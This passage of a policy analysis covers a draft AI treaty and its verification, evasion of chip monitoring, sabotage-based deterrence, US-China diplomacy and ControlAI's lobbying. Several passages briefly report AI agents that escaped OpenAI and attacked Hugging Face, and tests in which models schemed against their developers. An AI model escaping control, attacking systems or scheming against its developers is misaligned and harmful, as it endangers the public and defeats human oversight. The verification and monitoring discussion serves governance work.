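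Members could not normally sell AI chips or chip-making machines to countries outside the agreement, though outsiders could rent monitored chips. Access to hardware would therefore be the main reward for joining. Before leaving, a member would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment.

Taiwan makes an agreement especially difficult because it produces most of the world's AI chips and China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan does not belong to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it follows the treaty's principles and accepts inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

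### A suspected secret training run

Suppose a technician tells American officials that a warehouse in China holds 1,000 undeclared H100s and that a training run started there today. The draft entitles the technician to asylum and cancels any confidentiality agreement that would forbid the report. It also treats every unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so the officials would not have to prove the run's purpose.

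The United States notifies China, the Director-General and the council. China has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. Suppose it replies that the warehouse is a weather-forecasting centre. The United States doesn't believe this and requests a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. The council has to agree unanimously, so China must vote to have its own warehouse inspected. If the council agrees, China must let inspectors in within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials can search any vehicle that leaves.

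If the council votes immediately, the inspectors enter on the sixth day. By then 1,000 chips will have done about 5 × 10^23 operations, half the cap. A cluster of 10,000 would have passed the cap before China had to acknowledge the complaint, and would be at five times the cap when the inspectors arrived. That would break the agreement but might not be dangerous, since models trained with that much computation were public in 2025. The same cluster would need four months to reach 10^26 operations, so the procedure is fast enough to stop a much larger run if the tip comes early. The United States could probably save five days by requesting the inspection at once, because the draft does not require it to wait for an explanation.

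If the inspectors find a violation, the council can demand more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. China can veto each of these, as it could have vetoed the inspection. The United States would then have to rely on the draft's "Protective Actions", which any member with credible evidence may take without the council's permission. Except in an emergency, the member should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, where China also has a veto. After that, the member may sabotage the computers, seize the chips or bomb the building, as long as it publishes its reasons and says what would make it stop. The council reviews the attack afterwards, and the United States can veto any finding against itself.

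The procedure works much better if the warehouse is in a third country, because Washington and Beijing could order an inspection there without the host's vote. In a dispute between the two of them, the procedure can produce evidence and give diplomats a few more days, but it cannot settle a serious one.

### Ways to check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys the methods governments could use to check one another. Scher and Thiergart assume that a cheating government would be willing to spend billions of dollars, and think good verification should make a secret training run take more than 100 times as long. The table summarises the main methods. Its row on satellites comes from the MIRI draft.

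| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power records | Data centres with 10,000 chips or more | Available | Small sites, or chips in a factory that already uses a lot of power |
| Chip register, inspections and cameras | Declared chips that go missing | Available, given access | Chips that nobody declared |
| Tracking chips from the factory | New chips that never reach their buyer | Feasible soon, as fewer than 20 factories make them | Millions of chips already sold |
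| Location signals from chips | Chips in the wrong country | At least two years away | Chips whose secret key somebody has copied |
| Re-running declared work | False records of what chips did | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Work on undeclared chips |
| Slow data links between groups of chips | Nothing, but they make large training runs impractical | Needs small changes to existing equipment | Harmful use of finished models |
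| A secure processor beside each chip | Forbidden work on that chip | One to two years to develop, another to install | Back doors that a government has built in |
| Testing models in a sealed environment | A different model substituted for the tested one | Simple versions soon | Dangers that the tests don't bring out |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Almost any violation | Available | Secrets that only a few loyal people know |

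Location signals rely on the speed of light. A server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 km from the server. But someone who extracts the key can put it in another device near the server and move the real chip anywhere.

Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only through very slow data links with the outside. The slow links would be enough for serving customers but far too slow for an ordinary large training run. Answering a question requires sending only a few kilobytes of text out of the building. During training, the chips constantly exchange adjustments to the model's numbers, and one full set of adjustments for a model with 100 billion numbers is about 200 gigabytes. The method would fail if researchers learned to train with much less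 communication, which is one reason the MIRI draft restricts research on that subject.

Inspectors could also audit chip time. A data centre with 1,000 H100s has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a run of 10^24 operations takes about 281,000 at the draft's rate. If inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for more than 61% of the month, too little time remains for a forbidden run. However, a cheat could do part of the run each month or divide it among several sites. Even if inspectors confirmed 70% of the hours every month, the unexplained time would add up to enough for a full run within six weeks.

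Scher and Thiergart concluded that governments could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, although the vast majority of the methods needed years of research. Both can be true because inspectors with physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready yet. A government that won't accept foreign inspectors in its data centres has to wait for the technology.

A 2024 estimate put secure monitoring features on chips two to five years away. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and thought two to five more years was still the best guess. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, were more hopeful about the eventual result. They described six largely independent layers of checks, all of which a cheat would have to defeat, but many of the devices needed for these checks did not yet exist.

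The Hugging Face break-in is also a warning that inspectors could miss violations. OpenAI was slow to notice it despite having full access to its own computers, and a foreign inspector would know far less. But the inspector would have a simpler task, because it is easier to find out whether anyone is training a new model in a building than to understand what thousands of agents are doing.

### A precedent that fits and one that does not

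The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a fairly good precedent for an AI agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles, and scrapped nearly 2,700 of them. With no neutral authority above them, the two rivals inspected each other. Inspectors could be stationed outside a missile factory for up to 13 years, where they could weigh and sometimes X-ray the vehicles that came out, without entering the factory. Like AI chips, missiles can be counted and are made in only a few factories. But such agreements can break down, as this one did in 2019 when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating.

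INF-style inspections would work well for counting chips but poorly for checking how people use them. A banned missile is forbidden wherever it is, but a chip in a data centre could serve customers in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the more popular comparison, and people who want "an IAEA for AI" usually have it in mind. Much of the MIRI draft's language comes from it. The treaty has succeeded in keeping the number of nuclear states low, but it has not stopped all proliferation. India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without ever joining, and North Korea joined, left and then tested one. The world has survived these failures, but if Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, it might not survive a single failure of an AI treaty.

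Nuclear materials also differ from AI chips. Ordinary reactor fuel must be enriched much further before it can be used in a bomb, which gives inspectors something to measure. The IAEA also counts 8 kg of plutonium as enough for one weapon, and that amount doesn't shrink every year the way the number of chips needed for a dangerous model does.

### Shared standards, hotlines and sabotage

Governments could agree to much less than the MIRI draft requires, such as shared safety standards under which each country makes its own developers test models for dangerous abilities before release. Other governments would only have to confirm that the tests were honest and that the developer released the model it had tested, which wouldn't require finding every chip. Scher and Thiergart think computers could soon do a basic version of this check without revealing the model's secrets, but they warn that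 the science of testing is still young. Like any release test, shared standards would do little about a powerful model that a company or an army kept for its own use.

An incident hotline would require even less from governments. If escaped AI agents from an American company attacked Chinese banks, Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the American government. A quick call could prevent retaliation and help both sides shut the agents down. The hotline would not slow AI development, but it would be useful in a crisis even to governments determined to race.

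A third group of writers would rely on threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Each state would hold back from seeking dominance through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run, and if those failed, physically attack data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already more or less in this position, because data centres are easy to damage.

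Deterrence has an advantage over the other designs because it needs no signed agreement or foreign inspectors. It also gives both sides a reason to negotiate. But nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. No comparable event shows that a training run has become a bid for dominance, and some of the most important progress may be in algorithms that spies never see. A government might therefore misjudge the danger and strike too early or too late. Sabotage may also delay a developer that has kept copies of its model by only a few weeks.

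The MIRI draft contains much the same threat but ties it to published limits, so a government would at least know what might lead to an attack on its data centres. That seems better than leaving each side to guess. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also accept that carefully designed deterrence might help as an addition to cooperation.

### Cheating, war and the power of the inspectors

Critics of a treaty can point to the chips that governments have already lost track of. Scher and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If Beijing hid only 10,000 of them, it could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in four months. Better algorithms would make the problem worse. A secret cluster of 1,000 chips would need about three years for such a run today. If the research ban failed and algorithmic efficiency kept tripling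 each year, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in a little over four months two years from now, and in six weeks three years from now.

Supporters can reply that a cheater would have to hide more than chips. The project would need electricity, repairs and capable researchers, who would all have to keep quiet while foreign governments offered them asylum. AI chips also last only a few years, so a hidden stock would shrink unless somebody kept supplying it. These are good reasons to think that a pause of a few years could survive some cheating. They give much less confidence in a halt lasting decades, during which a small hidden project might become enough to build the prohibited AI.

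How reliable inspections must be also depends on what a country expects to gain. In an assurance game, fairly reliable inspections may be enough. But if leaders believe that a small secret lead would bring permanent dominance, they will want near certainty, which no method in the survey can provide.

The danger of war is harder to answer. The draft would permit a military strike on a country that had never signed it. Members would promise not to treat such a strike as aggression, but their promise would not bind the country attacked. Scher and colleagues base this on the right to self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article applies to an armed attack, and many lawyers would deny that a training run is one. They also cite the airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. Those strikes did not settle the matter, since Trump and Xi Jinping discussed a stalled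 war in Iran when they met in September 2026, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026).

A strike on the United States or China would be far more dangerous, since both have nuclear weapons. The threat is therefore most believable against weak countries, which are the least likely to build superintelligence. But without an agreement, an AI race could also provoke a preventive war, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn. A working agreement would reduce that danger, though if it failed, it would add a legal excuse for attacking. Negotiators could remove the clause on military action and keep the sanctions, which would make the agreement easier to sign. Governments that felt threatened enough could still use force.

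Either of the two great powers could veto the decisions of the draft treaty's technical body, so its inspectors would not amount to a world government. Power is concentrated in the council, where two governments could decide which models anybody on Earth may train. They could amend the treaty without the other members' votes, and either could keep the restrictions in place forever by refusing to lift them. India or France might well object to this more than to the limits themselves. Officials would also interview researchers and track their careers, which an authoritarian government could easily abuse.

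Scher and colleagues accept that the draft creates some of these risks, but they think the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is close and controllable. To someone who doubts either, the draft offers a permanent two-country monopoly as protection against something that may never happen. Adding countries to the council would spread power more widely, but each new member would have a veto, which would make inspections even easier to block.

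### Where diplomacy stands

The draft comes with a hypothetical path to full agreement. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks or hospitals. They would then open secure lines of communication, warn each other of large training runs and exchange confidential lists of data centres. Next, they would test ways of verifying limits before signing the full treaty. The remaining stages are for solving the safety problems and, eventually, building superintelligence.

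China's reply to Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026 showed how far away an international agreement is. His essay said that global pacing would require cooperation with China, but it also called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger and urged Washington to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies. Beijing responded to the part about chips. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said "confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI and called on all parties to work together.

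A government that wanted to catch up would say this whether or not it feared AI. But the objection has some force, because a country that slows down while its rival keeps better chips may be accepting second place. China also has its own security worries. Castillo and Chan (2026) note in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* that the head of its Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Xi said during his visit to Washington that AI must develop under human control. Neither man proposed a limit on training, and Xi also promotes open-source AI, which would be hard to combine with such a limit.

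The Washington summit produced an agreement on a hotline for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, which the two governments announced on 25 and 26 September. They scheduled the dialogue for November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, calls the summit's wider results modest. The American announcement refers to "Super Intelligence", while the Chinese one refers to AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The hotline belongs to the second stage of the MIRI path, and the two countries have skipped most of the first. Within days Trump had rejected the idea of working with China on AI safety, so the hotline may remain only an emergency line.

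Britain is trying to bring more countries in. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented it as an honest broker that could use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to arrange a global agreement in 2027 (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He also said that self-improving AI had "come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

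Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact would ask countries to make sure people can intervene in AI systems, report incidents and allow independent safety checks. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists no cap on compute or speed among the compact's terms, so it is closest to the shared safety standards described above. Burnham wants this agreement before a dedicated British AI law, although members of Parliament have pressed for stronger rules at home (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)).

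The G20 is a sensible place to try because the United States and China are both members, but it has no inspectors and its declarations aren't binding. Independent checks would mean little if each country chose its own checkers, so the compact's value for a later slowdown depends mostly on whether countries let foreign experts see anything. Burnham would also have to draft a text that both Xi and Trump could sign, and Trump has rejected global controls on AI.

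## How safety organisations try to persuade policymakers

On 11 September 2026, more than 70 British MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back a ban on building superintelligence in Britain, and to use the G20 presidency to seek an international one. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). ControlAI, which published the letter, had begun lobbying Parliament less than two years earlier with no contacts there. The group has described its methods in unusual detail, so its campaign is a good example of how lobbyists take a politician from a first email to a public commitment.

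### From a cold email to a signature

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* first calls for designing policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, such as automated AI research. It then calls for informing everyone with a role in the democratic process, from legislators and civil servants to journalists, and asking each to take a public position. ControlAI calls the plan obvious and says nobody had genuinely tried it.

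*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, describes the second step. Between late 2024 and May 2025 she briefed more than 70 members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. At first she looked for politicians with an interest in AI, but this was slow. Writing to strangers worked better than she expected. Many MPs were glad of a 45-minute briefing because they typically have three to five staff, who mostly deal with constituents' problems. If nobody answered, she kept writing, which she says never made anyone angry. At the end of a meeting she tries to ask which colleague might also be interested.

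Around 80–85% of the politicians one campaigner met knew AI mainly from occasional use of a chatbot. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" She therefore opens by showing politicians the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* and letting them read the names of the scientists and chief executives who signed it. If she began by saying herself that AI could cause human extinction, they would ask how a campaigner could know that. She then explains that developers train AI systems without fully understanding how they work, and describes tests in which models schemed against their developers. She points out that engineers have to show that a bridge or an aircraft is safe before anyone uses it. Opinion polls and newspaper cuttings help show that constituents care.

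Starting with famous names suits policymakers who have no time to check the arguments, but it doesn't help them judge how large the risk is. A politician persuaded by one list of experts might be just as impressed by a list of experts who disagree.

Some politicians suspect that chief executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. García Martínez replies that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. One politician assumed that a company's board would stop a dangerous project, and she answers this by asking whether boards always prevent harm. Others despair because governments have not even managed to remove videos of suicides from the internet. She tells them this is a reason to act before a technology is released. Another politician stopped her halfway through to ask what one legislator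 could possibly do, so she now mentions practical steps much earlier.

ControlAI first asks politicians to sign its campaign statement, which repeats the 2023 warning about extinction, says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. When García Martínez first showed the statement to MPs and their staff, they told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but one in three of the politicians she briefed signed it.

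The statement is stronger on the danger than on the remedy. It does not mention a ban, so an MP who wanted only compulsory safety tests could sign it. García Martínez explains in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that ControlAI argued for prohibition later, once it had a group of supporters to talk to. This order was probably sensible, but it means the number of signatures overstates support for a ban.

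### What the supporters did

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza, reports that 125 British politicians had signed by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. It also reports that 48.5% of politicians who had not signed before a meeting did so afterwards. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 supporters, so more than a third of the 125 probably signed without a meeting. García Martínez says the first ten were the hardest to win. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing colleagues, and recruitment sped up. ControlAI has also briefed the Prime Minister's office.

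Some of the signatories then used their positions in Parliament. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026, one of them specifically on an international moratorium. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) describes Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP, as leading the effort in the Lords. In March, with ControlAI's help, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored the amendment.

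In September, Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, ControlAI wrote the bill, and such bills very rarely become law. The government said the bill was not the right approach. Ben Lake, a Welsh MP whom ControlAI lists as a supporter, was to lead the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber on 19 November. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, reported that Lake would ask for binding rules and for Britain to lead international talks. Burnham took up the international part of that request on 30 November, but he had already talked about a global deal in September and still did not want a British law first.

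In Canada, a single adviser has done most of the work of persuading policymakers. Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, says that he has briefed more than 135 of the country's roughly 430 federal legislators since July 2025, and that more than 40 publicly support the Canadian statement. According to Andrea, in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Canadian parliamentary committees have heard from ControlAI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute.

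ControlAI's American campaign is at an earlier stage. By May 2026, its staff, equivalent to 1.2 full-time employees, had met 18 of the 535 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices. ControlAI counts briefings and constituents' messages in the US but gives no number of supporters. The campaign's director, Connor Leahy, has a harder job than his British colleagues because congressional offices have more staff and hear from many more lobbyists. The Casar–Sanders bill contains much of what ControlAI wants, but that is not evidence that ControlAI caused it.

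### Is that fast?

lgonza calls the British campaign one of the fastest and most efficient in recent British politics, after comparing it with eight others. The comparison has an obvious conflict of interest, which lgonza declares. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded, and they gave ControlAI the chance to comment on the draft.

ControlAI's figures also look less remarkable if we count only MPs, who have the most power over British law. Its 93 supporters at Westminster are split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 are MPs.

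| Campaign | MPs | Time | MPs a month | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | About 46 | 16 months | 3 | A bill that the government opposes |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature law | 192 | 5.5 years | 3 | The Commons shelved its bill in 2025 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 7 | A referendum in 2016 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 10 | The Climate Change Act 2008 |

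ControlAI recruited MPs as quickly as Zero Hour did, which is impressive because it had only about three people working on Parliament and most MPs had never considered its subject, whereas climate change and Europe were already familiar. But the campaigns asked MPs for different things, and The Big Ask's supporters only had to sign a parliamentary motion, which is a small commitment. Zero Hour also won the support of four times as many MPs as ControlAI without getting its law.

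### Other ways to reach a legislator

MIRI has much the same goal as ControlAI but puts more of its effort into publicly arguing for a halt. Since 2024 it has prioritised policy and communications over the technical research it was founded to do. It has drafted a treaty that governments could study if they became interested, and its staff say openly that nothing weaker would be enough. MIRI offers less help than most other groups to a legislator looking for a smaller measure to support this year.

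Policy institutes usually begin with what a legislator already wants to do. Congressional staff need definitions, legal text and answers to the other side's objections, which an institute can supply for free. Sometimes institutes also advise on procedure, as when the Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes one committee drawn from both chambers to deal with automated AI research. Institutes often do this work in private, which makes their influence hard for outsiders to judge. ControlAI now does some of this work too, as Sobel's bill shows.

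Expert testimony puts a warning on the public record, and the questions that follow show where legislators stand. On 30 September 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who leads the AI Futures Project, told a Senate subcommittee that he saw about a 50% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, compared the thousand or so agents that attacked Hugging Face with the far larger groups that such automation would produce. Bernie Sanders had planned a private briefing two weeks earlier for senators of both parties, with Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack (Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Senators can ask basic questions at a private meeting without looking foolish on television, an advantage García Martínez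 also found in her briefings. Public testimony requires an invitation from the committee, so somebody must already have persuaded the chair.

Asking constituents to write to their representatives takes the least effort of any method. ControlAI offers a form for this, and says that Americans have used it to send more than 195,000 messages. Its British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates won between 5 and 10 supporters directly, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Briefings won roughly one supporter for every two meetings. However, the emails take up hardly any of ControlAI's time, and they may have made it easier to get those meetings.

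### Asking for what is necessary or for what can pass

ControlAI and MIRI ask for a prohibition because they think nothing less would prevent extinction. They argue first that campaigners should be honest. García Martínez writes that a campaigner who believes humanity might die helps nobody by hiding that belief. A campaigner who talks to one party about extinction and another about jobs will also lose the trust of both when they find out.

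They also argue that a small request makes the danger sound small. If someone says that AI could kill everyone and then asks for annual transparency reports, a legislator may reasonably conclude that the warning was exaggerated. Nate Soares of MIRI has argued for years that listeners respond much better to people who state their fears plainly than to people who seem embarrassed by them. ControlAI's experience with the word "extinction" is some evidence for this, because the politically experienced advisers who predicted failure were wrong.

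People who prefer modest requests answer that collecting signatures does not change the law. They argue that legislators can pass a testing requirement with votes from both parties, and that it would create inspectors and legal powers that a later government could use in an emergency. In California, the governor vetoed SB 1047, but the weaker SB 53 became law a year later. A group that demands laws with no chance of passing may also lose access to the people who draft viable bills. ControlAI, for instance, refuses to support data-centre moratoriums because they do not address the risk of extinction, and this loses it potential allies in Congress.

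However, modest requests can fail as well. In June 2026 two members of Congress, one from each party, published a compromise draft called the Great American AI Act. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called it the best chance yet of significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. What can pass also changes. By 4 December three serious frontier AI bills were before Congress. All three would let the government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws, and one would let a regulator limit how fast a company's models improve. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. An adviser who asked in June only for what could pass then would have aimed too low. But only one of the bills has a Republican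 sponsor, so their stronger provisions may have made them harder to pass.

Some made-up numbers show where the two sides disagree. Suppose a ban would cut the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points, and a campaign gives it a 2% chance of passing. The campaign then cuts the expected risk by 0.1 points. If a testing law would cut the risk by 0.5 points, and a campaign gives it a 30% chance, that campaign cuts the expected risk by 0.15 points. But someone who thinks, as MIRI does, that a testing law would barely reduce the risk should work for the ban even at these odds.

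The campaign for a ban can also affect the chances of a testing law. It is worth as much as the campaign for the testing law if it makes that law look moderate and raises its chances by 10 points, but only a third as much if it makes the whole subject seem extreme and lowers them by 10 points. Nobody has measured this effect for AI. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested something similar for the animal-rights and climate movements in online experiments published in 2022. People became more supportive of a movement's moderates when its radicals used extreme tactics, but not when the radicals only made a radical demand. This is a reason not to count on a ban campaign to help weaker bills, though legislators may react differently from the participants.

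García Martínez would compromise on details but not on the main demand. She compares this to building a house, where it would be a mistake to lose the permit over a windowsill. Groups can also divide the work, with some asking for a ban and others drafting a bill that might pass. This works as long as the groups drafting the bill don't publicly dismiss those asking for a ban, and aren't called sell-outs by them.

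### The companies' lobbyists

Safety groups compete for attention with much larger organisations. According to a count cited by García Martínez, Amazon had 126 federal lobbyists in 2024, Alphabet 90, Meta 65 and OpenAI 18. Most of these 299 people would have worked on issues besides AI, such as tax and privacy, but they already knew the offices that ControlAI's one or two American staff were visiting for the first time.

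Britain publishes records of ministers' meetings, so the imbalance is easier to see there. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the industry, and roughly one with ControlAI. In the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. The comparison is somewhat unfair because ministers have good reasons to meet companies that might invest in Britain. ControlAI also concentrated on backbenchers, though it was ministers who rejected Sobel's bill.

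### The 2026 midterm elections

In the United States, both sides also spent money on elections through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future is the largest network on the industry's side. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to techyes' *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill*. Public First, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation, also has industry funding. Anthropic gave $20 million to its advocacy arm in February 2026.

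The two networks spent $50.7 million on the party primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI safety bill. He lost in June. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which relays an analysis by The Intercept, quotes him saying the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI." The original analysis, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), found that the committees were changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties. By 26 October Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, although its network had reported $34 million in cash.

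In November the AI industry's committees lost their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed also lost (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, which was on the opposing side, called the results "a crushing blow". AI and cryptocurrency committees together lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called, after spending $74.7 million on the losers and $28.3 million on the winners (White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). Much of that was probably cryptocurrency money, given how little Leading the Future had spent by late October.

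These races are poor evidence of what voters think about AI. Democrats won both chambers in November, so a committee that backed Republicans in close contests was likely to lose whatever voters thought of AI. Bores lost a primary in one New York district, where $21.3 million was spent on both sides, and it is hard to tell from a single race which side's money worked. The sums were also small compared with the $3.69 billion that outside groups spent on House and Senate races, a total reported in Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed*.

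Money can influence legislators without changing election results. A member of Congress who saw $21.3 million go into one primary might decide to avoid the issue of AI. After November, members may instead become more willing to take it up if they conclude that they can survive the industry's opposition. Hashim and colleagues expect spending in 2028 to far exceed what the committees spent this time.

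### Do companies lobby for what they say they want?

Pre-emption is a good test, because a company can praise regulation in general while asking Congress to override the states that have passed some.

Anthropic's record is fairly consistent. Amodei publicly opposed the proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and the company supported transparency laws in several states and donated to a group that wants stricter rules.

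OpenAI has both supported and opposed AI regulation. Sam Altman told senators in 2023 that the government should license powerful models, but two years later he told another Senate hearing that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Google also asked that month for federal law to override state laws. Altman has since welcomed federal safety standards, and he and Greg Brockman now want limits on superintelligence. But Brockman had earlier helped to fund a network that ran advertisements against the author of New York's safety bill.

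OpenAI can say that Brockman's donations are his own and that one federal standard is better than fifty state ones. The second view is respectable and consistent with calling for regulation. It would be insincere only if the company also worked to keep the federal standard weak. None of the three new bills in Congress offers pre-emption in exchange for tougher rules, so whether OpenAI supports any of them should be better evidence of its position than its essays are.

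Companies also lobby state legislatures. In Illinois, industry lobbyists urged legislators to copy the California and New York laws to create a "de facto" national standard, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. The bill passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5. It required outside audits, so it placed a real obligation on companies even though lobbyists had sought uniform rules. For most other bills, outsiders cannot check what a company asked for, because American disclosure forms list the bills lobbyists worked on but not the side they took.

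### Does lobbying change votes?

Political scientists have found it surprisingly hard to show that lobbying influences policy. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington over four years. The side with more money was not much more likely to win, and on most issues policy did not change at all. Existing policy reflects earlier fights, so whoever wants to change it starts at a disadvantage.

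In AI policy, both sides have the disadvantage of needing to change existing policy. Safety groups have to create limits where there are none, which is one reason a ban is so unlikely. The companies that want pre-emption need Congress to act, and so far they have failed to persuade it, even though they have far more lobbyists than their opponents.

Experiments give firmer evidence about smaller steps, such as getting a meeting. In a 2016 experiment by Kalla and Broockman, a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices to meet local supporters. When the group revealed that these supporters were political donors, senior officials were three to four times as likely to be available. The experiment measured access but not votes. ControlAI got its British meetings without donations, which suggests that persistence can sometimes substitute for money, at least where legislators have few staff and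 receive few requests for meetings.

Constituents' messages can affect votes. In an experiment in New Hampshire, Bergan (2009) found that emails from supporters of a smoking ban made state legislators considerably more likely to vote for it. Bergan and Cole later found that calls to Michigan legislators about an anti-bullying bill raised support by about 12 percentage points. But Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer worked with lobbyists on four experiments in two state legislatures and found no clear effect from direct lobbying. Constituents' messages would probably have less effect on a vote to ban superintelligence, because state legislators hear from few constituents about most bills and none of the measures in these experiments threatened a trillion-dollar industry.

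Nobody has comparable evidence for AI. ControlAI's conversion rate cannot provide it, because politicians who accept a meeting about extinction are likely to be more worried or curious than those who ignore the email, and some would have spoken up without the meeting.

Events may also explain why Congress has paid more attention to AI since the summer. By September 2026 dozens of members from both parties were promoting AI proposals after years of limited action, as Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026) reported. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* connects this attention to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents. If that is right, the attack did more to interest Congress than any campaigner did. But eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026)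 found little agreement in September on whether or how Washington should intervene.

ControlAI's first 125 British supporters had all signed by May, and Sobel had proposed his emergency powers in March, four months before the attack, so the attack cannot explain either. Most plausibly, briefings prepared a few legislators, and the attack then led others to listen to them. ControlAI deserves a good deal of credit for the wording of Sobel's bill and some for the group of MPs willing to support it. ControlAI has not yet changed a law or the government's position on a ban.

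ControlAI could learn more about its influence with little extra effort. It cannot meet every legislator at once, so it could choose at random whom to approach first, then compare what those legislators and the rest say in Parliament over the following six months. The comparison would have to include everyone chosen for the first group, even those who never replied. In Canada, one adviser took 16 months to brief about a third of the federal legislators. If he had chosen the order at random, the other two thirds could have served as the comparison group.

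## How safety organisations work with journalists and mass media

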